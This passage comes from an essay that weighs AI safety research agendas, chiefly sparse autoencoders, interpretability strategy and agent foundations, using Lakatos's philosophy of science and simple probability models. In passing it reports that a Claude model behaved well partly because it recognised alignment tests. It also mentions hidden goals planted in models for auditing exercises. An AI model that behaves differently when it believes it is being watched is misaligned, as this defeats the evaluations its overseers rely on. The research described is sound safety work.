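- A linear probe that read the rebuilt activations *x̂* instead of *x* also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE was apparently throwing away relevant information.

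This failed prediction raises Duhem's problem again. Smith and colleagues saw that the model might have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE was working as intended, or that it might have one that the SAE had failed to find. They concluded that current SAEs were the wrong tool for this job without needing to know which was true.

They said that this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other results pointed the same way. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs at first seemed to help with several tasks, such as spotting poor data, but that simple methods then did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal account of the same research, they admitted that this was discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!" Lakatos asked scientists who stay loyal to a programme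 only for this kind of honesty about its record.

Smith and colleagues gave SAEs a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They did not call SAEs useless, because it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". They would consider returning to SAEs if somebody made significant progress on the core problems, or if they saw an especially important and tractable research direction.

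### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that the team had given up on complete reverse engineering as well as SAEs. The team would instead work on problems whose solution might help within about ten years, and test its progress on measurable tasks. It said that in 2024 it had judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few latents. These scores improved, but nobody knew what they implied about understanding a model.

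Its leading example comes from Anthropic, another AI company, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in 0 per cent of its alignment tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers took a pair of contrasting prompts, found the direction in the model's activations that separated them, and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then recognised the tests less often and behaved badly about 8 per cent of the time. SAEs did no better at this than the single pair of prompts.

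Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that reports of the ambitious programme's death "have been greatly exaggerated". He argued that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on, and pointed to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits, the parts of a network that together perform a task. His group trains networks in which most connections are zero, so there is less to disentangle.

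Yogesh objects in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers must commit either to understanding the machine or to "moving the metric". Google DeepMind partly agrees, since a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would pass a test but miss a clever liar. But passing a test can require understanding, as in an exercise where researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and others tried to find it without being told what it was.

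Defenders of ambitious interpretability seldom argue from the history of science. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, comes closest by comparing the field to present-day biology. It argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed them and can inspect every part, and that biologists are not discouraged. This is a reason to expect eventual success, but it gives little indication of how long that will take. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* looks for a middle way, arguing that both camps are partly right and both miss something.

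More evidence against SAEs appeared in 2026. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could count how many an SAE found. In the conference version, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

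Both figures can be true because many sets of directions can rebuild the same data. Any two non-parallel directions are enough to describe every position on a flat map, so a perfect description does not show which two the mapmaker used. The penalty on using many latents should favour the true directions, but in this test it mostly did not.

Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), defend a narrower claim. They accept that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind, but recommend them for discovering concepts nobody has thought of. This looks like a retreat similar to Dumas's when he cut Prout's unit to a quarter, but it is not ad hoc₁ because researchers can test it, for instance by planting a goal in a model and checking whether SAEs help find it. The evidence so far is mixed. Google DeepMind credits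 SAEs with helping researchers find a hidden goal, but Kantamneni and colleagues matched them with simpler methods when looking for misleading patterns in data, which is also a kind of discovery.

### Are the two agendas degenerating?

The four questions about the historical cases give less tidy answers here, because neither agenda's history is over.

| Agenda | One programme throughout? | Degenerating? | What might bring it back? | Who is keeping it going? |
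|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Yes, since about 2013 | Hard to say: it had no record of confirmed predictions to decline from | A theorem that leads to a surprising, testable claim about a real AI system | Former MIRI researchers and a few small groups |
| Reverse-engineering networks | The aim has stayed the same while the methods have changed | SAEs partly; the wider programme probably not | A method that beats simple tools, or finds what they miss | Gao's group and others, while Google DeepMind calls it "one bet among several" |

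Agent foundations resembles the kinetic theory between Bernoulli and Clausius, when that theory had some correct mathematics and hardly any tests. Lakatos would protect such a programme for a while only if it would count as progressive without its rivals. It is hard to say that agent foundations would, because it has no confirmed predictions, but his standard was made for theories about nature and fits mathematics badly. MIRI's decision did not depend on that standard. Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that the work would finish in time, which might also be true of a healthy programme.

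Reverse engineering has made some successful novel predictions. Researchers using SAEs found latents that seemed to respond only to people and things the model knew facts about. If the latents had this role, changing them should alter what the model claims to know. When the researchers changed them, the model made up answers it would otherwise have said it did not know, or claimed not to know the answers to easy questions. A programme with such a result is not simply degenerating, and linear probes have not superseded it, because a probe can look only for what a researcher has already labelled. Google DeepMind left the programme because it expected more from other work, which is a better reason for leaving than the claim that the programme is finished.

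### What a deadline does

Patience is worth less when time is limited. Suppose that an agenda which will eventually recover has the same chance of doing so each year until it does, and that the average wait is *m* years. The chance that it recovers within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*). The chance of recovery within 5 years is 22 per cent if the average wait is 20 years, and 10 per cent if it is 50 years. If only one stalled agenda in five ever recovers, the chances for a stalled agenda picked at random fall to about 4 and 2 per cent.

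| Time available | Average wait of 20 years | Average wait of 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| 10 years | 7.9% | 3.6% |
| 30 years | 15.5% | 9.0% |
| No limit | 20% | 20% |

All these inputs are illustrations, and the one in five is a guess, because famous recoveries cannot show how often programmes recover. The waits are less arbitrary, since the kinetic theory took about 25 years to recover and Prout's hypothesis took 53, until the discovery of isotopes. The first two rows cover the periods that matter to the people who stepped back. Google DeepMind gives special weight to the possibility of powerful AI within 2 to 5 years and wants results within about 10 years, which is close to the median in MIRI's poll.

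The table also shows a tension in MIRI's position. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. If governments agreed to a lasting halt, the time available might grow from 5 years to 30. Assuming the table's shorter wait, that would raise the chance that agent foundations succeeds in time from about 4 to 15 per cent. A reader of MIRI's newsletter asked why an organisation that wants a pause would not pay for research to do during it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though he thought it good that the research existed.

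Waiting without results should also lower expectations. Suppose the average wait for a recovery is 20 years and an agenda has shown nothing for ten. An agenda that was going to recover would have a 0.61 probability of having shown nothing by then, and one that was never going to recover would certainly have shown nothing. This agenda's chance of ever recovering therefore falls from 20 per cent to (0.2 × 0.61) ÷ (0.2 × 0.61 + 0.8), or 13 per cent, and its chance of recovering in the next five years falls from 4.4 to 2.9 per cent. On these assumptions, each further year of waiting is less likely to bring a recovery than the one before, which partly answers Feyerabend's question about waiting a little longer.

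The famous cases may make recoveries look slower than they usually are. People remember long periods of neglect because they make good stories, but they don't describe Bohr's theory as having recovered from the Pickering lines, which troubled it only briefly. The old programmes also had very few workers, and a recovery that took a handful of theorists 25 years might take a hundred much less time. On the other hand, an average of completed recoveries leaves out programmes that have yet to recover, which makes the wait look too short, and this error need not cancel the first.

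### If AI systems do the research

AI could shorten the wait by making research less laborious. AI agents already do some of the work of investigating other models' internals, which Google DeepMind counts among the successes of interpretability. Demski is interested in using current AI to speed up safety research. Another reader of MIRI's newsletter wanted agent foundations to be ready for a time when AI systems can do much of the work but people can still direct it.

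If AI made an agenda's research four times as fast, an average wait of 20 years would become 5, and the chance of a recovery within 5 years would rise from 4.4 to 12.6 per cent. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the agenda lacked only labour. If half the wait was for a discovery in another field that AI did not speed up, the average would fall only to 12.5 years and the chance would be about 6.6 per cent. AI may also speed up the development of more powerful AI. If it shortened the time available by the same factor as the wait, *t*/*m*, and therefore the chance of recovery, would not change. Automation therefore strengthens the case for patience only if it speeds up alignment research more than it shortens the time available.

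Automated research would probably help the two agendas in different ways. A computer can check a proof about successor agents, but it cannot easily tell whether the proof uses the right definition of trust. Researchers can compare a new SAE with a linear probe quickly and with little compute, so AI agents could try hundreds of designs. But somebody still has to choose the test. Google DeepMind's researchers spent 2024 improving scores that taught them little, and faster work would only have improved those scores sooner.

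### A small reserve

When a stalled agenda has only a few per cent chance of recovery, it is hard to justify keeping a large team on it, but keeping a few people on it may be worthwhile. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. Moving three of them to a stalled agenda would take 5 to 10 per cent of that workforce. If the agenda has a 4.4 per cent chance of recovering within 5 years, and half of that chance depends on somebody continuing to work on it, the three would add about 2 percentage points to its chance of success. They should stay where they are if they could add as much to the success of the pragmatic work, which is quite possible for the tenth researcher on a programme but unlikely for the sixtieth. A foundation that strictly followed Lakatos's funding rule would not make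 this comparison.

The reserve also needs a stable home. Demski lost months of research time to the decision to close his team and the search for money. The reader who wanted the work ready for AI assistance at first thought MIRI had made a bad mistake in dropping the team. After talking to the team's members, he concluded that an institution of their own would be healthier than one whose leaders had no hope in their work.

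Keeping written records costs less than employing people, and cheap automated research would make those records more valuable, because an AI system could take up an old line of work only if somebody had described it. Demski came to dislike the highly secretive research he had seen at MIRI. He thought secrecy slowed the work by cutting it off from criticism, and he found it hard to see how secret results could do any good. Waterston's theory of gases was similarly cut off, because the only copy lay in the Royal Society's archives.

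Records of failure also matter. One reader asked MIRI for a postmortem on its agent foundations work. Smith and colleagues had in effect written one for SAEs, including the datasets, the jailbreaks and the methods that outperformed SAEs. They pointed out that such a test can measure later progress even when today's SAEs fail it. If a new design matches the linear probe on those unfamiliar prompts using only a few latents, anyone will be able to see that the 2025 prediction has come true.
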